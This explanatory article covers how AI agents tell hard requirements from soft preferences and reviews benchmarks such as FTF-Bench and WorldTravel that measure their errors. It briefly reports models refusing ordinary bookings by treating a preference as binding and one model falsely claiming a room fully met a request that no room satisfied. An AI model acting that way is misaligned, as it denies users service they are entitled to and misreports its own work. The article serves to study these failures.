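# How AI agents rank hard requirements above soft preferences, and how their failures are measured

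## What are hard requirements and soft preferences?

A hard requirement is a condition that an answer must meet to be acceptable, whatever its other merits. A soft preference helps rank the acceptable answers but never rules one out. Ordinary requests mix the two. Someone who asks for "a non-smoking room for two, with breakfast if possible" has stated two hard requirements and one soft preference. The two are also commonly called "must-haves" and "nice-to-haves", or "hard constraints" and "soft constraints".

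The distinction now matters in practice for AI because people give such requests to software that acts on them. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to prompts. A language-model agent combines such a model with tools, such as a search engine or a booking site, and works through a task in several steps. A multimodal model takes in images as well as text, so an agent that uses one can work from a screenshot of a hotel listing. Researchers measure and compare agents' performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method.

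### The rule for a correct answer

Each option the agent could return, such as a room, a product or an itinerary, is a candidate. The candidates that meet every hard requirement make up the feasible set. A correct answer follows from three steps:

1. Keep the candidates that meet every hard requirement.
2. If several remain, rank them by the soft preferences and return the best.
3. If none remains, say so and return no candidate.

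When exactly one candidate survives step 1, it is the answer, even if it meets no preference at all.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *First Things First*, write the rule as a formula for a benchmark of screenshots from shopping, booking and map or ride-hailing apps. For a candidate *o* and a requirement *r*, sat(*o*, *r*) equals 1 if the candidate meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. They multiply these values over all the hard requirements. The product is 1 for candidates in the feasible set and 0 for all others, because failing one hard requirement makes the product 0 even if the candidate satisfies a soft preference such as a sea view.

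In an invented example, a traveller needs a non-smoking room that sleeps at least two. They would also like breakfast, a sea view and free cancellation, in that order of importance. A booking site offers four rooms.

| | Sleeps | Smoking | Breakfast | Sea view | Free cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The request** | at least 2 | no | 1st wish | 2nd wish | 3rd wish |
| Room A | 2 | no | yes | no | no |
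| Room B | 2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Room C | 3 | no | no | no | yes |
| Room D | 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Step 1 removes Room D because it allows smoking. Room D is the only room with all three extras, so a careless agent will pick it. Rooms A, B and C form the feasible set, and the agent must use the preferences to choose among them.

If we change "at least 2" in the request to "at least 4", the feasible set is empty, because Rooms A, B and C are too small and Room D allows smoking. The correct answer is then that no room meets both requirements. An agent could easily miss this, because Room D is large enough and at least one of the smaller rooms is non-smoking. The agent may add that Room D would fit if the traveller could accept smoking, but that decision belongs to the traveller.

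### Three ways to rank the acceptable candidates

Step 2 doesn't define "best". Three common methods give different results on the original table, where the traveller needs space for two.

Strict priority order compares candidates on the most important preference and uses the next one only to break a tie. Room A is the only acceptable room with breakfast, so it wins regardless of the preferences lower on the list. Ju and colleagues instruct models that a product that meets preferences 1, 2 and 3 beats one that meets 1, 2, 4 and 5, even though the second product meets more of them.

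This method has a long history in programming. *Constraint hierarchies* (Borning, Freeman-Benson and Wilson, 1992) describes systems in which a programmer labels each constraint as required or as preferred at some strength, with as many strengths as the job needs. An unmet preference causes no error. *An Incremental Constraint Solver* (Freeman-Benson, Maloney and Borning, 1990) gives the example of a table in a document: the blank space between its lines must be greater than zero, and the whole table should preferably fit on one page. The paper calls a solution "admissible" if it satisfies all the required constraints. The best solutions are the admissible ones that no other admissible one beats.

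There can be more than one best solution. Suppose the traveller cares equally about breakfast and the sea view. In Freeman-Benson and colleagues' program, one solution is better than another at a given level only if it satisfies everything the other does and at least one thing more. If Room A has only the breakfast and Room B has only the view, neither is better, and the program picks one arbitrarily. A test with a single right answer therefore needs preferences that leave no such ties.

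A simpler method is to count the preferences each candidate meets and choose the one that meets the most. Room B meets two and Rooms A and C meet one each, so the answer is now Room B. Computer scientists know this method from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables can make every clause of a logical formula true. Many real problems have no such assignment, and one that satisfies nearly every clause is useless if it breaks a clause that matters. *Local Search Algorithms for Partial MAXSAT* (Cha, Iwama and colleagues, 1997) introduced a version in which a solution must satisfy every mandatory clause and as many of the others as possible.

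A weighted sum gives each preference a weight and scores a candidate by adding up the weights of the preferences it meets. *MaxSAT, Hard and Soft Constraints* (Li and Manyà, 2021) defines the corresponding problem in logic, which is to satisfy every hard clause while maximizing the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses. The answer depends on the exact weights, even when they follow the traveller's order of preference.

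| Method | Room A | Room B | Room C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Room A |
| Number of preferences met | 1 | 2 | 1 | Room B |
| Weighted sum, weights 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Room A |
| Weighted sum, weights 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Room B |

The weights 4, 2 and 1 always reproduce strict priority order, because each weight is larger than the sum of the lower ones. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, a sea view and free cancellation together outweigh breakfast. A benchmark must specify whether the traveller wants strict priority or allows lower preferences to combine in this way before it can mark Room A or Room B wrong. Room C loses to Room B under every method, because Room B has everything on the wish list that Room C has, plus a sea view.

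Hard requirements can safely go into the same sum as the soft preferences, without step 1, if the weight of each hard requirement exceeds the sum of all the soft weights. Jiang, Kautz and Selman (1995) state this condition in *Solving Problems with Hard and Soft Constraints*. The soft weights here are 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 9, so a weight of 10 for each hard requirement is enough. Room B then scores 25 and Room D scores 19. If each hard requirement had a weight of only 3, Room D would score 12 (3 for its size and 9 for the extras) against 11 for Room B, and the traveller would get a smoking room.

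Even safe weights do not solve step 3. If the traveller needs space for four, Room D still scores 19 and ranks first, because some room always has the highest sum. An agent that relies on the sum has to check separately that the top option meets every hard requirement. Weights also cause problems in practice. Cha and colleagues had to work out how much weight to give the mandatory clauses, and found that their type of search adds its own weights as it runs, which hides the original ones. Filtering first and ranking afterwards avoids these problems when the list is short enough to go through.

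### Why strict ordering must skip some preferences

Strict priority order can also fail when it is programmed in one natural way, as a series of filters that keep the candidates with breakfast, then those with a sea view, then those with free cancellation. Of the three acceptable rooms in the table, only Room A has breakfast, so the first filter removes the other two. Room A is the right answer, but it has no sea view, so the second filter removes it too and leaves no rooms.

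Taken literally, the formal definition in *First Things First* has this flaw. It starts from the feasible set, *S*₀, and defines each later set *S*ₖ as the members of *S*ₖ₋₁ that satisfy preference *k*. For the four rooms, *S*₁ contains only Room A, and *S*₂ and *S*₃ are empty. The written instructions that Ju and colleagues give to the models avoid the problem because they tell the models to compare products and pass any tie to the next preference. Candidates that all fail a preference are tied on it. Applying a filter only if at least one remaining candidate passes it would fix the formula in the same way, and Room A would remain in *S*₂ and *S*₃.

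Barták (1998), in *Guide to Constraint Programming*, proves that if any options meet all the hard requirements, a sound ordering always leaves at least one of them with no better alternative, as long as each preference is either met or failed. Otherwise, every acceptable option would have a better one, forming an endless chain. In a sound ordering, no option is better than itself, and an option that is better than a second is also better than anything the second beats. Each option in the chain would therefore be better than all the earlier ones. Since options that meet exactly the same conditions are tied, each would need a new combination of met and unmet conditions. A finite list of conditions has only finitely many combinations, so the chain must end.

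A best answer may not exist when preferences are judged by how closely an answer meets them. In Barták's example, a number must be greater than zero and should preferably be as close to zero as possible. Half of any such number is also greater than zero and is closer to it, so no answer is best. Barták also shows that a best option exists whenever the set of options that meet the hard requirements is finite and non-empty, so this problem does not arise when choosing from a list of hotels.

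### How an answer goes wrong

An agent can fail at any of the three steps. The table below names each failure and gives an example from the four rooms.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading, by over-constraining | The agent treats a soft preference as a hard requirement. | It insists on all three extras, finds them only in Room D, rejects that room for smoking and reports that nothing is available. |
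| Misreading, by under-constraining | The agent treats a hard requirement as optional, or ignores it. | It takes "non-smoking" for one more wish and ranks Room D first. |
| Violation | The agent returns a usable answer that breaks a hard requirement. | It notes that the room must be non-smoking, then books Room D. |
| Invalid output | Nobody can use or check the answer, because it is missing, malformed or names something that does not exist. | It recommends "Room E", which the site does not offer. |
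| Failure to abstain | The agent returns a candidate although the feasible set is empty. | The traveller needs space for four, and the agent offers Room D. |
| Poor choice | The agent returns an acceptable candidate when a better one is available. | It books Room C. |

Ju and colleagues give two examples of such errors in hotel recommendations. In the first, the user required a single king bed and space for four guests, but no room had both. The model recommended a room with two double beds, a balcony and a partial ocean view, and claimed that it fully met the request. It should have abstained by answering that no room met the hard requirements. In the second, the user wanted a room for two at no more than $300 a night and preferred a rating of at least 8.5. The model treated the preferred rating as a hard requirement and replied that no rooms were available. It should have offered the rooms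 that fit the price limit and the number of guests.

These categories overlap because misreading concerns how the agent understood the request, while the rest concern what it returned. An agent that books Room D may have misunderstood the request, or it may have understood it and then lost track of the smoking rule. Both mistakes lead to the same booking, but researchers can tell them apart by giving the agent gold labels, a correct list of which conditions are hard and which are soft. If it still books Room D, misreading cannot explain the error. Failure to abstain also involves a broken requirement, but it needs its own name because no other room would have been right.

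### Other meanings of "hard" and "soft"

As defined above, hard requirements are binding, unlike soft preferences. Much of the research on AI uses "hard" and "soft" to mean something else, so it is easy to misinterpret results when comparing papers.

Researchers who study instruction following, or whether a model does what its prompt says, often call a constraint "hard" if a program can check it. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models on complex instructions, gives "output valid JSON" as a hard constraint (JSON is a standard data format) and "in an encouraging tone" as a soft one, because tone requires judgement. *Step-by-Step Mastery* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, and counts as soft those limits on content, situation and style that fixed rules cannot verify.

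Soft constraints of this kind are not optional. Hong and colleagues build training data in which good responses follow all the constraints, and they produce bad responses by dropping or reversing the soft ones. In hotel booking, too, whether a condition is required is separate from whether a program can check it. A light sleeper may need a quiet room, though no field in the listing settles whether a room is quiet. Free cancellation is easy for a program to check, but the traveller in the example could do without it. A high score on "hard constraints" in this literature therefore shows that a model meets the conditions a program can test, but not whether it would give up breakfast for a non-smoking room.

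Planning benchmarks also distinguish what the user chooses from what the world imposes. *DeepPlanning* (2026), a benchmark of travel and shopping tasks, uses "preferences" for the user's binding requests, such as a three-star hotel with a washing machine, and "constraints" for what the agent discovers while planning, such as an attraction that is closed that day. TravelPlanner, an older trip-planning benchmark, nearly reverses these labels. As *ATLAS* (2025) describes it, its "hard constraints" are the strict rules in the user's query, such as a budget or a type of cuisine, while its "commonsense constraints" cover unstated practical logic, such as a sensible route. A plan has to satisfy both. The washing machine would therefore be a preference in DeepPlanning and a hard constraint in TravelPlanner, but a plan without it would fail in either benchmark.

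*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), usually known as RFC 2119, defines the words that internet standards use for requirements. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MAY marks an item that is truly optional. SHOULD falls between them. There may be good reasons to ignore the item, but only after one has understood and weighed the full implications. A soft preference demands less than this, since an agent can pass over a sea view simply because a room with breakfast ranks higher. Bradner also tells authors to use such words sparingly, and only where systems could not otherwise work together or where some behaviour could cause harm. Travellers also have reason to set few hard requirements, because adding one can shrink the set of feasible options but never enlarge it.

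Bradner adds that the force of these words depends on the standing of the document in which they appear. For agents too, how strongly a condition binds is separate from how much authority its author has. Suppose the company that runs a booking assistant tells it to favour partner hotels where it can, and the traveller says the room must be non-smoking. The company may well have more authority over the assistant than the traveller does, but its instruction is still only a preference, and a non-smoking room in a hotel outside the partner scheme respects both instructions. Because the two do not conflict, this case falls outside research on instructions ranked by authority, which is about which instruction prevails in a conflict.

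## Can agents tell the two apart in an ordinary request?

The strongest models of 2025 picked the right option about 80% of the time when a request mixed hard requirements and soft preferences in everyday speech. Giving them a correct list of which conditions were hard and which were soft raised their scores by less than three points. Several open models, which anyone can download and run, scored only about 20% to 35% on the same requests, and the list at least roughly doubled their scores.

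These results come from FTF-Bench, the benchmark in *First Things First*. Ju and colleagues built it from more than 3,500 pairs, each with a screenshot and a request. The screenshots show shopping, booking, and map or ride-hailing apps. The model has to name the right product or service, or reply that none qualifies.

### Screenshots, requests and distractors

Volunteers collected the screenshots, including home pages, product pages and shopping carts, from several apps in each area. Ju and colleagues then gave each image to Doubao-Seed-1.6, a multimodal model from the Chinese company ByteDance. They instructed it to draft hard requirements, soft preferences and a correct answer, using only what the image showed. The instructions differed for three settings, defined by the number of candidates in the feasible set.

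In the single-answer setting, exactly one candidate meets every hard requirement. The list of requirements must also be minimal, meaning that removing any one of them might let several candidates qualify. In the multiple-answer setting, several candidates meet every hard requirement, and applying the preferences in order of priority leaves only one.

In the unanswerable setting, no candidate meets every hard requirement, although each requirement is met by at least one candidate. Every candidate fails only one or two requirements, so a careless model will encounter several near misses. The request for a single king bed and space for four guests is an example.

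The items also contain distractors, wrong candidates that look attractive. In the first two settings, a distractor breaks a hard requirement but meets more of the top preferences than the right answer does. Room D in the hotel example, the smoking room with all three extras, would be a distractor of this kind. In the unanswerable setting, most candidates meet some of the preferences, which makes it harder to notice that none is acceptable.

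With distractors like these, over-constraining and under-constraining tend to produce different wrong answers.

| Setting | Correct answer | Likely result of over-constraining | Likely result of under-constraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | The one acceptable candidate | The model reports that nothing qualifies | The model picks the distractor |
| Multiple-answer | The best acceptable candidate | The model reports that nothing qualifies, or loses the best candidate | The model picks the distractor |
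| Unanswerable | No candidate qualifies | The model is still right | The model picks a near miss |

The refusal over a preferred hotel rating belongs in the second row, under over-constraining, because three rooms were acceptable.

A model then rewrote each list of conditions as a single remark a customer might make. For the hotel example, the request could read, "There are two of us and we can't have a smoking room. Breakfast would be great, and a sea view too if there is one." The remark has to preserve the difference between binding and optional conditions, as well as the order of the preferences.

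Four trained annotators checked the drafts, and at least two reviewed each item independently. They judged whether the request was realistic, whether the answer was right and whether each condition was in the correct category. They settled disagreements by discussion or passed them to a senior annotator. They found an error in 28.62% of the draft answers. About two-thirds of those errors were in requests they also judged unrealistic. Among the realistic requests, about 12% had a wrong answer.

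### Scores with and without gold labels

Ju and colleagues tested twelve models in two settings. In "Direct", the model receives the everyday request and has to work out which conditions are binding. In "Upper", it receives gold labels that sort the same conditions into hard requirements and soft preferences. The "Upper" score is meant as an upper bound on how well a model could do if it understood every request perfectly. The difference between the two scores estimates how much error comes from misreading the request.

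The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models, first in Direct and then in Upper. The last column is the share of errors in Direct that disappeared in Upper, calculated from the averages.

| Model | Single-answer | Multiple-answer | Unanswerable | Average | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.91 → 88.89 | 82.26 → 84.20 | 78.55 → 81.72 | 81.75 → 84.26 | 14% |
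| GPT-5 | 85.21 → 83.57 | 78.10 → 80.73 | 80.24 → 82.95 | 80.86 → 82.49 | 9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 77.78 → 82.67 | 80.03 → 80.41 | 83.09 → 83.31 | 79.68 → 82.33 | 13% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 78.66 → 80.09 | 76.99 → 81.70 | 84.05 → 83.80 | 80.59 → 82.24 | 9% |
| Llama 4 | 55.48 → 58.36 | 54.45 → 55.93 | 36.94 → 44.43 | 51.99 → 55.03 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.99 → 61.16 | 20.10 → 58.25 | 18.64 → 47.59 | 21.05 → 57.69 | 46% |
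| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.25 → 70.66 | 70.17 → 70.55 | 50.58 → 53.08 | 66.57 → 67.72 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.76 → 71.26 | 35.12 → 74.75 | 29.62 → 83.09 | 34.48 → 77.60 | 66% |

The first four models are proprietary and the other four are open. The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. The remaining four models, all from the older LLaVA family, averaged between 20% and 26% in Direct and between 43% and 51% in Upper.

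Gold labels, which mark the binding conditions, helped in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and setting, but the gains varied widely. The 7B and 72B Qwen models gained 37 and 43 points on average, while the 32B model gained barely one. Even with the labels, Llama 4 and the 32B model scored only 44% and 53% on unanswerable requests.

The averages do not weight the three settings the same way for every model. Those for Llama 4 and the 7B and 32B Qwen models fit a test in which about one item in six is unanswerable, while those for Gemini and GPT-5 fit one in which nearly half are. The 72B model's Direct average also fits the one-in-six weighting, but its Upper average would then be about 74.7 instead of 77.60, and its gain would be 40 points instead of 43. Scores within a single setting are therefore a safer basis for comparing models.

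### How much of the error is misreading?

Ju and colleagues conclude from the gap that most errors come from failing to parse and prioritize what the user asked for, rather than from visual perception alone. That fits the 72B model, which made about two-thirds fewer errors once it had the gold labels. It is roughly half true of the 7B model. It fits the LLaVA models less well, since gold labels removed only 27% to 35% of their errors.

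The claim does not hold for the strongest models. With gold labels, each of the four proprietary models made at most 14% fewer errors and still got 16% to 18% of the items wrong. The claim also fails for Llama 4 and the 32B Qwen model. Llama 4's average rose by only three points with gold labels, although *First Things First* lists it among the models that improved substantially.

The gap can understate or overstate misreading. It understates it when a model also makes a different kind of error on the same item. Suppose a model mistakes "non-smoking" for a wish and also gets the price of a room wrong. Gold labels correct only the first mistake, so the answer may stay wrong, and then the misreading does not add to the gap. This matters most for weak models, which make many other errors.

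The gap can also be too large. Besides marking conditions as hard or soft, gold labels split a conversational remark into separate items, which may help a small model even if it already knew which conditions were binding. Giving models the same conditions as an unlabelled list would control for this, but Ju and colleagues report no such test. The rewriting step may also inflate the gap. If "must be non-smoking" becomes "I'd like a non-smoking room", the answer key still marks the condition as hard, and a model that naturally reads the new sentence as a preference will lose the point in Direct. The annotators checked for such errors, but the number they missed is unknown.

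### What remains after the labels

The errors that remain when gold labels are supplied could come from misreading the image, comparing the candidates incorrectly, or mistakes in the answer key. FTF-Bench does not separate these causes. Supplying every candidate's details as text along with the gold labels would rule out misreading the image as a cause of any remaining errors.

Other research suggests that multimodal models often misperceive images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models according to their cause. Visual perception accounted for 53% of them and abstract reasoning for only 5%. Most of the rest were failures to infer something that the image implied. However, its tasks involve judgements such as which way a person is facing or whether an object would fit somewhere, while much of the information in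 a hotel listing is printed text. The result makes it plausible that misread images cause some of the failures in FTF-Bench, but it does not show what share.

A small error rate could produce a remainder of this size. With four rooms and three hard requirements, an agent has twelve facts to check. If it gets each one right 98.5% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all twelve right only 83% of the time. Not every error would change the final choice, but longer lists and more conditions add more chances for error.

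*ComboShoppingBench* (2026) found a similar build-up of errors in a newer model. Its tasks require an agent to fill a basket within a budget while using coupons. GPT-5.5, with reasoning mode on, scored above 83% on both the checks of meaning and the rule-based checks, but it failed nearly 40% of whole tasks. The models tested usually met most requirements and missed a few, and tasks with more requirements offered more chances to miss one.

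An agent can also read the request and the listings correctly and still compare the candidates badly. In a purchase described by *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had to spend no more than $140, get at least 12 months of warranty and put quality first among the products that qualified. It found two that qualified, one at $91 with a quality score of 82 and one at $108 with a score of 96, and bought the cheaper one. The purchase met the hard requirements, but the model failed to apply the stated preference for quality. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

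Mistakes in the answer key probably contribute too. Ju and colleagues give no error rate for the finished benchmark, but as an illustration, if the annotators missed one in ten of the wrong draft answers, nearly 3% of the items would have a wrong key. That would account for only a small part of the remaining 16% to 18%.

Gold labels sometimes lowered scores. GPT-5 fell from 85.21% to 83.57% in the single-answer setting, and Doubao fell by a quarter of a point on unanswerable requests. A labelled list may draw attention to preferences that are irrelevant to a single-answer item, where the hard requirements alone determine the answer. The distractor meets more of those preferences than the right answer does. But the drop is small enough that it could be chance variation in a single run.

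Something similar happened in *WorldFact-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge if images match facts about the world. An agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B did better overall when it was told the correct name of what the image showed, but its score on one type of question fell from 25.29% to 22.64%. With all the reference information supplied, the agent scored 74.89%, up from 18.46%. The remaining errors show that a model can have the right information and still misjudge an image. *WorldFact-Bench* cautions that readers cannot identify the cause of every error from such scores, and the same caution applies to the Upper scores in FTF-Bench.

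### Why the 7B and 72B models failed

Oddly, a model with 32 billion parameters does far better in Direct than both a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Ju and colleagues propose that the 7B model breaks requirements because it cannot reliably tell them from soft preferences (under-constraining), and that the 72B model follows the wording of the request too closely and treats preferences as requirements (over-constraining).

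The scores on unanswerable requests count against the second explanation. Over-constraining can only remove candidates, and these requests have no acceptable candidate, so a model that treats every wish as binding should correctly answer that nothing qualifies. The 72B model was right only 29.62% of the time in Direct, its worst result in any setting. It scored 83.09% with gold labels, which shows that it could refuse.

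The explanation could still hold if the 72B model treats all the conditions as binding, finds that no candidate meets them, and then offers the closest match. But a model that does this is no longer enforcing any of the conditions. It will give up a hard requirement to satisfy two soft preferences, which amounts to under-constraining.

The 7B model's score of 18.64% on unanswerable requests fits under-constraining, but it scored nearly as badly in the other two settings, and so did the 72B model. Answers in an unusable format would also produce low scores in all three settings. Counting the wrong answers by type in the settings where an acceptable candidate exists would help decide between these explanations. Frequent refusals would point to over-constraining, frequent choices of the distractor to under-constraining, and frequent unusable answers to a formatting problem. The results for individual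 models give only the percentage correct, so they don't allow this comparison.

*First Things First* charts error types in an appendix, but the chart cannot fill the gap. Annotators found the errors while checking the benchmark's items. Broken hard requirements were frequent, preferences treated as mandatory were less so, and preferences in the wrong order were occasional. The chart does not compare the 7B and 72B models, so it does not support the idea that they fail in opposite ways.

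Another result suggests that the 7B model's collapse was partly due to how the test was run. For their training experiments, Ju and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the benchmark and tested several models on it. The 7B model scored 39.78% in Direct on this subset, against 21.05% on the full benchmark. Chance should rarely produce a difference of more than about four points, and the other three models' scores differed by about three points or less. Ju and colleagues treat the subset as representative and do not explain the discrepancy. Gold labels raised the 7B model's score by 23 points on the subset, compared with 37 on the full benchmark, so misreading still looks like a serious problem for this model, but its size is uncertain.

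### The prompt, the judge and the settings

The FTF-Bench prompt gives models the rule for ranking hard requirements above soft preferences, so the benchmark does not test whether they already know it. The prompt states that a product missing any hard requirement is disqualified, explains how to compare the rest by priority and includes the exact sentence to use when nothing qualifies. Few real customers would include such instructions. An agent given only the customer's request might do worse, and its developer would have to add the rule to get comparable results.

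The prompt also gives conflicting instructions for cases where exactly two candidates are acceptable. One instruction is to use the preferences only if "more than 2" candidates remain, and another is to use them whenever multiple products qualify. Since every model received the same instructions, the conflict is unlikely to have changed the overall findings, but it may have lowered some models' scores in the multiple-answer setting.

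Doubao drafted the benchmark's requests, judged whether the models' answers matched the key, and was also one of the models tested. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, showed why this is risky. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for a translation test and score the translations that all three produced. Each model ranked itself first. The bias was stronger when a model did both jobs than when it only wrote the texts and an independent program scored the translations. The advantage Claude Opus 4 gave itself grew from 0.09 to 0.55 of a place in a ranking of three.

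The danger is probably smaller in FTF-Bench, because people checked the items and deciding whether two product names match leaves less room for favouritism than rating a translation. Doubao also did not come first overall. It scored highest on unanswerable requests in both Direct and Upper, but by less than a point.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, is a larger source of uncertainty. When Ju and colleagues varied it for Doubao in Direct, the results changed a great deal.

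| Correct answers (%) at temperature | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 84.05 | 73.61 | 62.28 | 61.37 | 77.55 | 77.81 |
| Single-answer | 78.66 | 88.16 | 79.41 | 81.10 | 90.24 | 89.47 |
| Multiple-answer | 76.99 | 80.57 | 80.96 | 79.10 | 82.89 | 82.29 |
| Average | 80.59 | 81.70 | 72.21 | 71.92 | 82.65 | 82.38 |

Ju and colleagues describe the variation in overall accuracy as moderate and the tendency to refuse as stable. Those descriptions seem inconsistent with a range of nearly 23 points on unanswerable requests. The scores do not rise or fall steadily with temperature, and Doubao's answers at other temperatures matched its answers at temperature zero on only 70% to 78% of the items. By comparison, gold labels never changed a proprietary model's score by more than five points in any setting. The small changes in the strongest models' scores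 are mostly gains, so they are unlikely to be pure chance, but the size of the gain is not a sound basis for ranking those models.

### A direct count in a newer model

Researchers using FTF-Bench have to infer misreading from final answers. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) describes a system that lets them inspect it directly, label by label. A language model translates the user's request into a formal language that marks every condition as a hard or soft constraint. An ordinary program then turns this into code, and a solver does the filtering and ranking to find the best answer.

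Goel and colleagues counted the wrong labels that Gemini 3.7 Flash, a newer model than any in the FTF-Bench results, gave to conditions in 180 travel requests. They had adapted the requests from TravelPlanner so that words such as "must", "should" and "prefer" showed how binding each condition was. The count left out conditions that were always hard, including the budget, the party size and the destination.

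| Correct label | Conditions | Mislabelled | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft preference | 124 | 17 | 14% |
| Hard requirement | 116 | 5 | 4% |

This model treated preferences as hard requirements about three times as often as it did the reverse. Treating a preference as hard made no difference in 11 of the 17 cases, and treating a hard requirement as a preference never caused a failure. The system failed on 27 of the 180 requests, and confusion between hard and soft can explain at most six of those failures. Some of the system's other errors came from ranking preferences wrongly against one another.

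Confusing a preference with a hard requirement is sometimes harmless, partly because of how the ranking works. Suppose breakfast is the traveller's first preference, but the agent treats it as a hard requirement. If any acceptable room offers breakfast, strict priority order would select a room with breakfast anyway, so the mistake changes nothing. It matters only when no acceptable room offers breakfast, because the agent will then report that nothing is available. If the agent instead demotes a hard requirement to a preference, the requirement can still be met, as long as some candidate satisfies it without giving up anything the agent ranks higher.

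A misread condition is much more likely to lead to a wrong answer in FTF-Bench. Its distractors are designed to mislead a model that overlooks a hard requirement, and its right answers often miss some of the preferences, so a model that insists on them will reject the right answer. A model could therefore misread the same share of conditions in two tests and fail at very different rates. The travel requests are probably closer to everyday requests in this respect, though their wording is more regular than most people's speech. Goel and colleagues suggest testing less explicit language next.

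### When is "should" binding?

To count misreadings, researchers need to know the correct reading, but they disagree on what some common words mean. In the travel requests, "should" marks a strong preference, which ranks above "would like" but can still be overridden. *MAESTRO* (2026), which describes a booking agent that keeps track of what its user wants, groups "should" with "must" and "only" as a sign that the user will accept nothing else. Bradner's definition for internet standards falls between the two. The travel test would therefore count an agent that followed the MAESTRO rule as misreading "should", even if many travellers use the word that way.

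Both sets of rules treat unclear wording as a soft preference by default. This keeps the agent from telling the user that nothing is available because of a condition they would have given up. But if the user mentions a hard requirement only casually, the agent may book something they cannot accept, such as a room that sets off an allergy.

Longer phrases can be just as hard to classify. Goel and colleagues described a condition as "the one thing we will not trade" in one of the problems they wrote themselves. The model made it a hard constraint, which they marked as an error because they meant it as the most important soft preference. Many people would have read it as the model did, and the researchers' own list of cues for the travel requests classifies the similar phrase "non-negotiable" as hard.

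Even a correct label may become outdated when the user changes their mind. Participants in the user study for *U-Define* (2026), a planning tool that accepts hard and soft constraints, felt free to try out plans and revise their soft constraints several times. In *MAESTRO*, the agent upgrades a preference to a hard requirement if the user first states it with words such as "ideally" or "if possible" and later repeats it without them. A traveller who begins with "ideally with breakfast" and then asks for "a room with breakfast" would no longer see rooms without breakfast.

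## Do agents break requirements they have been given plainly?

Yes, agents often break plain requirements when the requirements depend on one another. In a benchmark of European city trips, the best model, GPT-5.2, met every hard requirement on about a third of the trips when working from text and about a fifth when working from screenshots. People did so on 78% of a sample of the same trips. Not every failure involved a plain requirement, because the models had to infer some of the rules from hints.

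Researchers at Humanlaya Data and ByteDance Seed, ByteDance's AI research group, built the benchmark, *WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It has 150 trips, 30 each in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. The agent has eight tools for looking up attractions, restaurants, hotels and routes, and may call them up to 30 times. In the text version, the tools return written descriptions. In the multimodal version, they return screenshots of web pages, where a sold-out time may appear only as a grey button. Both versions use the same trips, so the difference in scores shows how much working with screenshots lowers them, which FTF-Bench could not isolate.

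The information the agent needs is spread across several pages. Entry times are on a booking page, the recommended length of a visit is in a travel guide, and journey times are in a table for the whole city.

### The rules of a schedule

WorldTravel's hard constraints all concern time. In the formulas below, activity *i* starts at *s*ᵢ and finishes at *f*ᵢ, and activity *j* comes next.

| Hard constraint | Meaning | Formula |
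|---|---|---|
| Entry slot | The visit starts at one of the times available for booking, *R*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ ∈ *R*ᵢ |
| Opening window | The whole visit falls within the venue's opening times, *W*ᵢ | [*s*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ] ⊆ *W*ᵢ |
| Minimum visit | The visit lasts at least *p*ᵢ | *f*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ ≥ *p*ᵢ |
| Travel and arrival buffer | The next activity leaves time for the journey, τᵢⱼ, and for queues or security checks, δⱼ | *s*ⱼ ≥ *f*ᵢ + τᵢⱼ + δⱼ |

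Most of these limits come from the venues, while the user mainly decides where to go. The limits are still hard requirements, because a traveller cannot enter a closed museum. But WorldTravel provides little evidence about whether an agent respects conditions that users set, such as a non-smoking room.

The soft constraints are also unusual because each has a single right answer. The agent has to state the exact cost of each ticket or meal and name the one hotel that fits the user's description, so a wrong price is a mistake rather than an unmet preference. Wang and colleagues report an average of more than 15 constraints per trip, but that includes the soft ones, and each trip has between 6 and 13 hard constraints.

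In one of the trips, a family of four spends 5 August in Berlin. They want to visit the DDR Museum, the Berlin Story Bunker and the cathedral, and to eat at two restaurants they name.

| Activity | Arrive by | Start | Minimum stay | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR Museum | 9:45 | 10:00 | 2 hours | 12:00 |
| Lunch | | after 12:00 | 1 hour | after 13:00 |
| Berlin Story Bunker | 13:45 | 14:00 | 4 hours | 18:00 |
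| Cathedral | 18:15 | 18:30 | 2 hours | 20:30 |
| Dinner | | after 20:30 | 2 hours | after 22:30 |

The schedule has little slack. The family has 105 minutes between leaving the museum and reaching the bunker, and lunch takes 60, leaving 45 for two journeys. By the last formula, the journey from the bunker to the cathedral can take at most 15 minutes.

Suppose the agent books the museum for 11:00 instead. The visit ends at 13:00 at the earliest, which leaves too little time for an hour's lunch before the bunker. If the agent moves the bunker to 15:00 to make room, that visit ends at 19:00 and the family misses its 18:30 entry to the cathedral. Even if both new times were free, neither booking page would show these conflicts, so the agent can find them only by working through the rest of the day.

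Wang and colleagues deliberately made the trips this tight. They started from a schedule that worked, then blocked entry times and cut the number of available tickets, often until no other schedule was possible. Real travellers usually have more room to adjust, so agents probably fail less often on ordinary trips.

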